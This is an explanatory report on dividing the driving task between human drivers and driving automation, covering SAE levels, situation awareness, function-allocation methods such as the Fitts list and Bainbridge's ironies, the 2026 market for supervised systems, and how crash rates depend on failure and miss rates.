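# Dividing the driving task between driver and automation, and why better automation can make the pair less safe

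## The driving task, the driver's roles and the levels of automation

Driving automation is hardware and software that steers a car, controls its speed, or does all of the driving for sustained periods. In most cars that have it, a person behind the wheel must still notice and correct the automation's mistakes. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a task the human does, which the machine does, and which they do together.

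As the automation improves, the driver has to step in less often, and people who are rarely needed tend to respond late, badly or not at all. Crashes can therefore rise while the software gets better. Pilots ran into versions of this problem before drivers did. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) lists what aviation research has found in people who watch a machine for long periods: distraction, fatigue, too much trust, fading skill and a poorer grasp of what is going on. Handing over control is also harder in driving, because a car at motorway speed keeps moving while its driver works out what to do, whereas a control-room operator can often stop a task and restart it.

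### The three layers of driving

Driving consists of three layers of activity that take place on different time scales. This usual scheme goes back to work by the psychologist John Michon in 1985, and *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) gives a time scale for each layer. The innermost layer is steering and speed control. The driver keeps the car in its lane and at its distance from the car ahead, making corrections that take between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. The middle layer consists of manoeuvres, such as changing lane, crossing a junction or going round an obstacle, which come up every few seconds or minutes. The outermost layer is route choice, which occupies the driver only occasionally, over minutes or hours.

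Each layer requires a different kind of watching. To stay in lane, the driver checks the road ahead at short intervals, and more often at high speed, in dense traffic or on a bend. To manoeuvre, the driver looks for cues that something will soon need a response, such as a brake light or a ball rolling out between parked cars. To follow a route, the driver looks at the signs occasionally. Merat and colleagues point out that manoeuvring requires the driver to detect and respond to events almost continuously in stop-and-go traffic or on a winding mountain road, but far less often on a straight, empty country road.

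In a car without automation, a driver must watch the road to keep correcting the steering, and so also sees hazards such as a brake light or a ball. Once the car steers itself, the driver has to choose to look. Lapses happen in ordinary driving too, but the need to steer counteracts them. Merat and Louw make this distinction between monitoring a system one controls and monitoring one that controls itself. They also doubt that open eyes and a hand on the wheel are good evidence of supervision, because a supervisor must also understand when to act.

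### The SAE levels

The common vocabulary for dividing these layers between person and car comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which cover the two inner layers but not route choice. The levels are easiest to tell apart by asking who must notice a problem and how quickly that person must act.

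| Level | What the car does | Who must notice a problem | How soon a person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake in an emergency | The driver | At once |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver | At once |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver | At once |
| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, under set conditions | The car; the person must respond to its request and to obvious faults | Within seconds of the request |
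| 4, high automation | All the driving and the safe stop, under set conditions | The car | No person has to act |
| 5, full automation | The same, wherever a person could drive | The car | No person has to act |

At every level up to Level 2, the car may take over more of the steering and braking, but it recognises only some of what can happen on a road, and the driver has to notice the rest without being alerted. At Level 3, the car checks its own performance and issues a takeover request, which signals the driver to resume driving. In the 2018 edition of the same document, SAE International says that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and that the request comes early enough for a typical person to respond properly. A set of SAE International slides calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a "bright line", where the driver's task changes from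 detecting objects and events to detecting alerts.

Detecting an alert is much less demanding than watching the road. SAE International compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm. The duty at Level 3 extends slightly beyond alerts. If part of the steering linkage snaps and the car pulls hard to the left, the person has to take over even without a request, but they aren't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

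People often misunderstand three features of the scheme. First, a level describes the role the maker intended for the driver, whatever the driver actually does, so someone who ignores the road with cruise control on "still has the role of driver". Second, a level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. Third, the document imposes no requirements, so a Level 2 label does not guarantee that the car checks whether the driver is watching, or that an ordinary person could keep watching for two hours. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it brakes only when a collision is imminent, and such a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

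The "set conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker designed the automation to work. One of SAE International's examples is slow traffic on a motorway in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The boundary of the domain matters as much as the level of automation inside it, because the driver's role can change there. Merat and Louw imagine a car that can operate at Level 4 in a few areas, Level 3 in some and Level 2 in most. When the car moves from a Level 4 area to a Level 2 area, the person in the driver's seat has to start supervising. If the next area allows no automation, they must start steering, braking and watching for hazards all at once.

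### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

A driver needs situation awareness to act well. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, the researcher Mica Endsley formally defined the term in 1995 as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next.

A driver is in the middle lane of a motorway at 110 km/h. Forty metres ahead, in the slow lane, a lorry is doing 90 km/h, and beyond it a car is towing a caravan uphill. A van is coming up behind in the fast lane. Perceiving means seeing the lorry, the caravan, the van and the lorry's indicator, which has just started to flash. Understanding means realising that the lorry is catching the caravan and wants to pull out. Foreseeing means working out that in a few seconds the lorry will be in the middle lane and the van will be blocking the fast lane, so the driver should ease off now. At a closing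 speed of 20 km/h, the driver has about seven seconds before reaching the lorry, which is plenty of time to slow down.

This time the car is steering while the driver reads a message. The driver looks up when the lorry is already across the line and fifteen metres away, which leaves less than three seconds. The driver sees the lorry at once but does not know about the van, so swerving into the fast lane seems the natural way to escape.

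A driver who has stopped following the driving task is out of the loop and must rebuild awareness before acting well. Merat and colleagues, a working group with members from universities, carmakers and government bodies in Europe, North America and Japan, trace the phrase to a 1972 American patent on automated aircraft control. They found that some researchers used it to mean only that the driver's hands and feet had left the controls, while others meant that the driver's attention had left the road. Even the group's own members began with different ideas of what "the loop" was. They propose distinguishing between being in, on and out of the loop, according to whether the driver physically controls the car and how closely the driver monitors the situation. An attentive supervisor, who has let go of the wheel but is still aware of the surrounding traffic, is on the loop.

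Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment that gives some idea of the harm done when drivers look away from the road. Each participant made two automated drives. In one, they kept their eyes on the road by reading words off roadside message signs; in the other, they also worked at a visual search puzzle on a screen near the gear lever. Both drives included a silent failure, which the automation does not detect and so does not announce. When participants had been doing the puzzle, they took longer to regain control after the failure and strayed out of their lane significantly more often, and their gaze moved erratically as they tried to take in what they had missed. The experimenters had told them to look at the screen, so the result doesn't show how often drivers of a good system would look away of their own accord.

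### How a car that fails less can crash more

Suppose a carmaker halves the automation's failure rate, meaning how often per mile it does something that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. If the share of failures that drivers don't correct triples, crashes rise by half, so the driver and software together are less safe even though the software has improved. Crashes increase whenever the uncorrected share grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Merat and Louw report that people over-trust a system more when they rarely see it fail. This supports the idea that drivers correct a smaller share of failures as automation improves, but it doesn't show whether the drop is large enough to increase crashes.

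Better automation can make the pair less safe in two designs. In constant supervision (Level 2), the driver watches the road throughout and corrects errors at once, including silent failures, which the automation does not signal. Good automation undermines this role because the driver checks for hours, finds nothing, and starts to feel that watching is pointless. In standby (Level 3), the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. The design allows the driver to be out of the loop, so the driver is not at fault for it, and safety depends heavily on the seconds after the request. Standby also leaves silent failures uncovered, which supervision in principle does not. If the automation does not detect its own error, it makes no request, and the driver has no prompt to take over.

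Level 4 avoids this problem within its operational design domain because it does not rely on a person. Some engineers try to avoid it through shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer at the same time so that the driver's hands are never idle.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Most systems sold to private buyers need the driver to supervise them. *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* (Levin, 3 December 2026) describes the American market. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, both hands-free systems, keep pace with motorway traffic, follow the lane and pass slower cars automatically, but they do not handle interchanges or merges. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) aims to drive the car from the owner's driveway to the destination. With all three, the driver remains responsible for noticing every error, so the "Full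 Self-Driving" in Tesla's name is inaccurate.

Such systems are no longer limited to expensive cars. BlueCruise costs $49.99 a month, $495 a year or $2,495 outright after a free trial. Ford plans to put a second-generation version in the Fathom, an electric pickup that starts at $28,350 and goes on sale in autumn 2027. Every Fathom will have the necessary sensors and computers. The new version will handle interchanges, merges and splits from one motorway ramp to another.

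The next step is city driving. Ford wants BlueCruise to drive from home to destination within the next few years, handling traffic lights, four-way stops and pedestrians while the driver supervises. Levin writes in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Tesla's system, once an oddity, is now a target for much of the industry. Rivian plans a wide release of its own door-to-door system in 2027, and BMW will start with Germany the same year. Toyota is reportedly aiming for 2028, while Stellantis and Nissan are buying the technology from the British company Wayve. Mercedes-Benz is the furthest along of this group. It scheduled an early-access programme for MB.Drive Assist Pro in some Californian cities for December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, and Levin expects the full launch in spring 2027.

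The industry calls these products "Level 2++". SAE International's definitions do not allow such a level, and the 2018 edition rejects intermediate levels such as 2.5 because they blur who is responsible for what. The plus signs refer to what the car can do, and the driver's duty is the same as with an ordinary Level 2 system on a motorway. That duty is probably harder to carry out in a city, where the street demands work at the middle layer of driving nearly all the time and a pedestrian can step off the kerb two car lengths ahead.

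The European carmakers that had promoted Level 3 are pulling back from it. In February 2025 Stellantis announced that its STLA AutoDrive, which included a hands-off, eyes-off Level 3 function, was ready for use. It has since shelved the project, and no customer has been able to buy the system, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), published on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on 27 August 2026. The same article reports that BMW plans to drop its Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series and that Mercedes is shifting its focus to supervised systems. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, published on 12 November by the German trade magazine Autohaus, described both companies as leaving Level 3 for the time being. Mercedes has removed Level 3 from new cars in the United States and paused its development, the Ukrainian site Auto24 reports in *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто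 в США* (2026). These are press accounts, not company statements, but they agree with one another. They cover only European groups, so they do not show what American, Japanese or Chinese makers will do.

The reasons given are mostly commercial, and they don't show that supervision is the safer of the two designs. Analysts at Mobility Global, cited by 凤凰网, blame a narrow operational design domain, high cost and too little use. Liability is also a concern for the maker, because once the driver may look away, the company takes on part of the responsibility for the driving and has to prove that the car can cope with a long list of rare situations. A supervised system leaves that responsibility with the customer and can work on far more roads.

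Level 4 automation has developed separately, in taxis. Walford reports that at the start of December 2026, fully driverless service had just begun on the Las Vegas Strip and robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents. Mercedes does not expect fully autonomous cars before 2030.

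## Deciding which driving functions to automate

To divide the driving between person and car, a designer first lists the functions that driving requires and judges whether a person or a machine can do each one. The designer then checks what this provisional division leaves for the driver, and revises it if that is more than a driver can manage.

Stanton and Marsden, in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, applied this procedure to cars in the 1990s, drawing on experience with automated cockpits. They list seven driver tasks: signalling, steering, accelerating, waiting, yielding, stopping and calculating. Engineers propose mainly technical ways to perform each task, human factors specialists propose ways that rely on people, and the two teams then work out combinations. If they find no acceptable way to perform a task, they go back and define it differently. The teams also plot each task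 on a chart that shows how well a person and a machine would each do it. Stanton and Marsden placed the seven tasks on such a chart only as an illustration, so the positions are not evidence about whether a person or a machine should perform each task.

Many designers use simpler rules, three of which Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. Comparison allocation gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Leftover allocation automates everything that technology can do and leaves people the rest. Economic allocation automates a function only where this costs less than employing a person. The driver of a private car is unpaid, so a carmaker following the economic rule can easily leave the driver whatever would be expensive to automate.

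### The Fitts list

The best-known comparison of people and machines dates from 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a report on the future of air traffic control. The report made eleven statements about what each did better. They wrote that people are better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning from rules, and doing many things at once.

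The list lasted because it is short, applies to almost any machine and gives a definite answer. Practitioners still used it more than any other technique in the late 1990s. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, designers using most methods still allocate functions primarily by comparing human and machine abilities, and consider cost, regulations and workers' health afterwards.

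Critics object that the list treats functions as separable, fixed and independent of context. The objection about separability matters most for cars. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, rather than simply taking a person's place in a task. Automating only the steering, for example, also removes the driver's need to keep looking at the road.

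Abilities also change. Inagaki points out that people may lose their advantage when they are tired or short of time. Machines improve, and software now perceives patterns and generalises from examples, two abilities that Fitts and his colleagues reserved for people. A designer who keeps the list up to date therefore assigns more functions to the car every few years. Abilities also depend on context. A camera that finds lane markings better than a driver in sunshine may do worse in snow. Inagaki quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's complaint that using the list properly requires data for each context, and that such data mostly do not exist.

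Jordan had attacked the idea of comparing people with machines in 1963. Jordan argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so designers who compare them end up designing people out of the system. Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary. According to Inagaki, Sheridan would drop the comparison, as Jordan did, but keep the facts about what each does best.

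The list still has defenders, who reply that its critics offer engineers no answer of their own. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together", which doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate the brakes. The defenders also point out that far more people cite the 1951 report than read it. In it, Fitts and his colleagues advised "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. They warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose manual skill, and they wanted people to have active tasks. They also suggested that machines should monitor people.

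This defence works better for the report than for the list. Engineers automate routine and precise work first, so the list's eleven statements describe fairly well what ends up automated. But a designer who uses only the list misses the warnings elsewhere in the report. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

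### Bainbridge's argument about what remains

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered what work is left for people once engineers have automated everything they can. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator in a control room watches an automated process and steps in when something goes wrong. Her argument rests on premises that one can accept or reject separately:

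1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the others, which form an arbitrary collection and include the abnormal situations.
2. Skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The unpractised operator also finds it hard to tell whether the process is misbehaving because of a fault or because of the corrections.
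3. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the process, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
4. The operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong. The situation then calls for unusual actions, and so for more skill than normal work does.

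Automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. It also removes the easy parts of the job, which used to give the operator practice.

Bainbridge also argues that people monitoring a display can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She adds that engineers install the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so a person can't check its decisions step by step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

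Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, apply this reasoning to cars and call the driver's share of Level 2 a textbook case of leftover allocation. But the premises don't all apply equally well to driving. People who use automation only on motorways still get plenty of practice steering through town every day, while people whose cars drive from door to door don't. Bainbridge's worry that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work may then apply to drivers too. The premise about knowing the current state applies more strongly in a car, because a driver may have only seconds to catch up. Monitoring is easier in one respect, since anyone who looks can see that a lorry has stopped. But the driver can't see whether the car has detected the lorry, and finds out only when the car fails to brake. By then, the driver has lost part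 of the distance needed to stop.

Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop itself. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. For slower failures, operators can keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is too late.

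Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Carmakers are badly placed to provide that training because they sell to anyone with a driving licence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, use "irony" for a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply the idea to Bainbridge's own discipline, human factors engineering, and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

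### Stages and levels

Bainbridge gives reasons against automating everything possible, but a designer still has to decide how much to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. When a car approaches a traffic jam, its sensors measure the distance to the last vehicle. Its software works out how soon the two would collide and chooses between braking and changing lane, and then the brakes act. A designer can automate any of these stages and leave the others to the driver.

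Each stage also has its own level of automation, on a scale from 1 to 10 that Sheridan and a colleague devised in 1978 and that is separate from the SAE levels. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests a single one. At level 5, it acts if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9, it acts on its own and tells the person less at each level, and at level 10, it ignores the person.

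In Inagaki's example from aviation, a collision avoidance system detects that two aircraft are about to collide, works out an escape and tells the pilots to climb or descend. They should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. The system suggests one course of action, so Inagaki puts its decision stage at level 4. It cannot move the aircraft, so the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. A single label such as "partly automated" would hide the fact that the early stages are extensively automated while the pilots control the last one.

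To use the model, a designer picks a provisional level for each stage and predicts the effect on the person in four respects:

- mental workload
- situation awareness
- complacency, meaning that people check the automation less often than its reliability warrants
- loss of skill

If the predicted effects on the driver are bad, the designer tries a different level of automation or automates a different stage. Designs that pass are then judged on a second set of criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. For example, a system that highlights a pedestrian on the windscreen automates information acquisition. The driver still steers and brakes, so skill should hardly suffer, and a false highlight would do little harm. A system that swerves by itself automates all four stages, and a false detection could send the car into the next lane.

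Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another critic that a scheme based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which would explain a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. Canellas and Haga note that Sheridan himself said in 2018 that levels of automation were never meant to prescribe designs. The four stages are still useful for setting out the options, but designers need trials with real drivers to find out how each option affects them.

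### Requirements for the whole division

A division of the driving task can leave the driver with an impossible job even when the assignment of each function looks sensible. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) lists five requirements that any division should meet, based on a review of problems in aviation and elsewhere. The least demanding is that each party can perform every function it is given. Many designs in which a person watches for rare failures do not meet even this requirement.

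The driver and the automation must also each be able to perform all their functions at the same time, under realistic conditions. Average workload doesn't show whether they can, because automation tends to lower the average and raise the peaks. Feigh and Pritchett describe pilots who have little to do in cruise until a controller changes their route, when they must reprogram the automation, answer the controller and find new charts all at once. Stanton and Marsden found a similar pattern. Routine flight, where pilots already had little to do, was automated quickly, which made them more bored, while automation gave them even more information to process during take-off and landing. In a car, the peak might come at roadworks, where the lane markings disappear just as the traffic bunches up.

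Next, the division must not create too much coordination work. Every split adds new tasks, such as checking which functions the car is currently performing. The division must also suit how the work unfolds over time. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of an aircraft in which the pilot controls the pitch while the automation controls the engine thrust. Changing the thrust also alters the pitch, so the pilot has to keep correcting for the automation's adjustments.

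Timing is also why Inagaki wants designers to ask who does what and when. No fixed division of tasks would work for a whole flight. Pilots usually control both course and altitude during take-off, may give altitude to the automation while climbing, and often hand over both in cruise. The division also has to change when a car leaves a motorway for a village street, so most driving automation relies on traded control, in which driver and automation perform the same task at different times. The drawback is a series of handovers, each of which the driver has to notice and understand.

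Finally, Feigh and Pritchett require designers to divide the task deliberately and early. Once engineers have built the sensors and displays, changing the division is expensive, and companies tend to compensate for a poor one with procedures and training. A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, provides measures for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Designers can apply them to computer models before any hardware exists, and later to simulator trials and real operations.

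The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has a stricter rule in its human factors standard. Designers may automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing the person's involvement, situation awareness or own performance. Taken literally, that would rule out automated steering for a supervising driver, because letting go of the wheel reduces involvement. Few carmakers could accept that reading, but the rule still puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate.

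### Functional resonance analysis

These requirements imply that functions affect one another. To find out which ones do so in a particular manoeuvre, a designer can use functional resonance analysis, a method developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. The analyst describes each function by six aspects: its input, its output, its preconditions, the resources it uses, whatever controls it, and the time available. The output of one function may be an input, precondition or resource for another, and these links join the functions into a network.

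The analyst then considers how each output can vary in timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). The analyst follows the links to see whether later functions amplify or dampen a variation, and looks for ways to keep it within safe limits. The method does not aim to remove all variation, because people's small adjustments often make things go right.

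Suppose a driver wants to overtake a lorry on a country road. The input to pulling out is a judgement about the gap in the oncoming traffic, and a clear view past the lorry is a precondition. Engine power is a resource, and the next bend limits the time. If the driver underestimates an oncoming car's speed, the judgement is imprecise and the driver pulls out into a gap that is too short. A powerful engine dampens the error because the driver gets past the lorry sooner, while a lorry driver who speeds up amplifies it.

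In *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) used this method to compare a human driver with an automated car when overtaking. They built their model from documents and from observations and interviews in a driving simulator, and a focus group of peers checked it. To find out how much each function varies, they interviewed drivers and automation experts and made more observations in the simulator. They concluded that developers should aim for automation that adapts to the situation and collaborates with the driver, rather than full automation.

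That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study covers one manoeuvre, the estimates for the automated car are based on what experts expected of it in 2021, and the researchers did not measure crashes. The model is more convincing as a way to show dependencies, which a plain list of functions does not show.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

So far, "who does it" has mostly meant who is able to do it. Merat and Louw, building on 2012 work by Flemisch and colleagues, distinguish this ability from authority and responsibility. Authority is what the person or the automation is allowed to do, including whether it may take over a function or hand it to the other. Responsibility means having to answer for the result. The driver of a car without automation has all three, but automation makes it possible to split them up.

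The most common problem is giving someone responsibility for a task without the ability to do it. Canellas and Haga illustrate this with a two-person team in which only your teammate has received the instructions for the job. You know that your teammate may stop without notice, that you must then finish the work at once, and that any failure will be your fault. They consider a Level 2 driver to be in the same position. The comparison exaggerates a little, because drivers do know how to drive, but they don't know when the automation will no longer be able to handle the driving.

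Feigh and Pritchett trace the problem to how designers assess machines. People consider whether a human colleague can be held responsible for the outcome before handing over a job, but with a machine they often consider only whether it can do the task in expected conditions. The person then remains responsible for the outcome but may have no way of telling whether the machine is right, and must either trust it or repeat its work.

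Problems also arise when a driver has the authority to take control but not the ability to drive safely. A driver who has been reading for an hour can usually take back the wheel at any moment, even when this is unwise. Merat and Louw suggest that a person should have less authority to take over after a long period of automated driving, and ask whether a car that is working properly should hand control to an impaired driver who requests it.

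Withholding authority from the automation can also do harm. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning that they were about to hit the ground, and immediately began to climb at full thrust. They had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, and the plane crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. The automation would have helped the pilots do what they were already trying to do, so this case leaves open the larger question of who should override whom in an emergency.

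### Dividing a motorway drive

Suppose a designer has to divide five motorway driving functions between the driver and the automation: keeping in lane, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, choosing the speed, detecting stationary obstacles, and judging when to switch the system off. The table shows the division that follows from the Fitts list as written, and a revised one that accounts for what the driver is left to do.

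| Function | Division by the Fitts list | Revised division |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Car: routine work that needs smooth, precise force | Car, if it also detects obstacles reliably; otherwise driver and car together |
| Following distance | Car: quick response | Car, with a gap long enough for whoever must detect obstacles |
| Speed choice | Driver: judgement | Car sets an upper limit for the conditions; driver may always go slower |
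| Stationary obstacles | Driver: perceiving patterns | Car, with the driver as a second observer; otherwise a driver who is still steering |
| Switching off | Driver: judgement | Car refuses to work outside its domain; driver may switch it off at any time |

Dividing the task by the Fitts list produces something close to an ordinary Level 2 system. Each entry seems reasonable on its own, but problems arise from how the entries interact. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h, 1.5 seconds, or 50 metres, behind a van that hides a broken-down lorry in the lane. The van swerves round the lorry when it is only 40 metres away, which puts the lorry 90 metres ahead of the car. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 79 metres to stop. This leaves the driver 11 metres, or a third of a second, to notice the lorry and start braking, and no driver can react that fast.

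With a gap of 2.5 seconds, the time available rises to 1.3 seconds, which may be enough for an alert driver. At 100 km/h with the same gap, it is almost two seconds. So the distance and speed settings determine how hard it is to detect the obstacle in time, even if the car never gets too close to the van. Automating lane keeping also makes detection harder, because a driver who isn't steering is less likely to be looking at the road when the van swerves. Dividing the task by the Fitts list therefore leaves the driver to detect obstacles, while automating the other functions takes away the time and the habit of looking needed to do it.

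If the car detects stationary obstacles reliably, the designer should have it perform all four stages of that function, from sensing the lorry to braking for it. If it does not, the driver has to detect them, so the designer should leave the driver enough of the steering to keep them watching the road. The designer should avoid a car that steers itself but depends on the driver to spot the lorry.

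The car and the driver can handle different stages of choosing a speed. The car reads the speed limit, measures how far its sensors can see and works out the highest speed from which it could stop within that distance. The driver can always reduce the speed, and may have reasons to do so that the car has no information about, such as a sick child in the back.

The last function, deciding when to use the system, seems to be purely a matter of judgement, so the Fitts list points to the driver. The SAE definition of Level 2 quoted by Canellas and Haga also has the driver determine "whether/when engagement and disengagement" of the system is appropriate. They object that drivers are unlikely to know when it is appropriate, because the relevant limits are hidden inside the automation. A driver can see that it is raining but not that the camera is about to lose the lane markings. Merat and Louw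 recommend that the system work only in suitable settings, which transfers most of the judgement to the car. The driver should keep the authority to switch the system off, because the car can rule out only conditions that its makers have defined and its sensors can recognise. If gravel has spilled across the lane and the software has no category for it, the driver must still decide whether to switch the system off.

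## Calculating the crash rate of driver and automation together

A designer who relies on the driver to correct the automation can estimate the resulting crashes from two numbers: the automation's failure rate and the miss rate, which is the share of failures that the driver does not correct in time. Their product is the number of crashes per mile that come from uncorrected failures:

crash rate = failure rate × miss rate

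In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) use this product for test cars, which companies run on public roads with a supervisor behind the wheel. They suggest that a similar analysis would suit the more capable partly automated cars sold to the public.

Drivers can miss a failure by reacting too late or by reacting in time but doing the wrong thing. If they react in time to 98% of failures and handle 95% of those correctly, they correct 93.1% and miss 6.9%. Keeping their eyes on the road would therefore prevent only some of these misses.

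The formula is true by definition as long as both numbers refer to the same failures. Measuring the miss rate separately can lead to mistakes. Suppose a car drives a fifth of its miles at night but has four-fifths of its failures then, and drivers miss 2% of failures by day and 10% at night. Averaging over miles gives a miss rate of 3.6%, but the correct figure, averaged over failures, is 8.4%. A test with an ordinary mix of day and night driving would therefore predict fewer than half of the crashes.

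### When fewer failures mean more crashes

If engineers make failures k times rarer, crashes increase only if the drivers' miss rate grows more than k-fold. Because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%, this can happen only if it started below 1/k, and the possible increase is largest where drivers missed the fewest failures. If drivers already miss 20% of failures, a tenfold improvement can't increase crashes, since crashes would halve even if every driver stopped watching. If drivers miss 1%, the same improvement increases crashes once the miss rate passes 10%.

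The table applies the formula to three versions of the same car's software. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real car.

| Software | Miles between failures | Failures missed | Miles between crashes | Crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Improved | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Mature | 5 million | 1 in 2 | 10 million | 100 |

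The improved software fails a hundred times less often than the early software, but drivers are 500 times as likely to miss each failure, so there are five times as many crashes. Drivers would have to miss no more than 1 failure in 100 to keep crashes from increasing. The mature software fails 500 times less often than the improved software, while the miss rate rises only tenfold, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, so crashes become fifty times rarer.

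A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would correct the early software about twice a week. The improved software would fail about once a year, and if failures come at random, more than a third of drivers would see none in a given year. These drivers have good reason to think the car has become safer. The evidence that it hasn't is a rate of one crash per driver every twenty years, which only someone with records from many cars could detect.

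### Comparison with human drivers

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) that police reported 6.18 million crashes over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or one crash per 533,000 miles. Compared with that average, a driver using the early software crashes just over half as often, one using the improved software 2.7 times as often, and one using the mature software about one-nineteenth as often.

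The comparison is rough. NHTSA counts each crash once, however many vehicles it involves, so if every crash involved two vehicles, a car would crash about once every 266,000 miles on average. NHTSA's count misses many minor collisions because police never hear of them, whereas the formula includes every failure that ends in a collision. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of road deaths in 2024, so a sober driver is probably safer than the benchmark.

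Crash rates also depend on severity. In the same NHTSA figures, an injury crash occurred about every 2 million miles and a fatal one about every 91 million. The death rate has since fallen from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

A designer can also work backwards from the benchmark to find what share of errors drivers could miss. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, director of the car-testing firm AMCI Testing, says of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that "maybe it will take 500 miles or 1,000 miles", but at some point it will get something wrong. If each error would otherwise cause a crash, drivers could miss only about 1 in 1,070 at 500 miles per error, or 1 in 533 at 1,000 miles, to match the average. The real requirement is looser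 because many errors are harmless, and Mangiamele's figures are an impression rather than a measurement. Even so, drivers may need to catch well over 99% of the system's dangerous errors to match the safety of average human driving.

### Announced and silent failures

A single miss rate hides a large difference between failures that the car announces and silent ones, which give the driver no prompt to look up. With separate miss rates, the formula becomes:

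crash rate = failure rate × (announced share × miss rate when announced + silent share × miss rate when silent)

Suppose the car fails once per 10,000 miles, drivers miss 1% of announced failures and 20% of silent ones, and every missed failure causes a crash. Over 100 million miles, the car fails 10,000 times. If it announces half of these failures, drivers miss 50 announced failures and 1,000 silent ones, so there are 1,050 crashes, or one per 95,000 miles. If it announces 90%, drivers miss 90 announced failures and 200 silent ones, so there are 290 crashes, or one per 345,000 miles. Announcing 90% of failures instead of half therefore reduces crashes by 72%, even though the software fails just as often.

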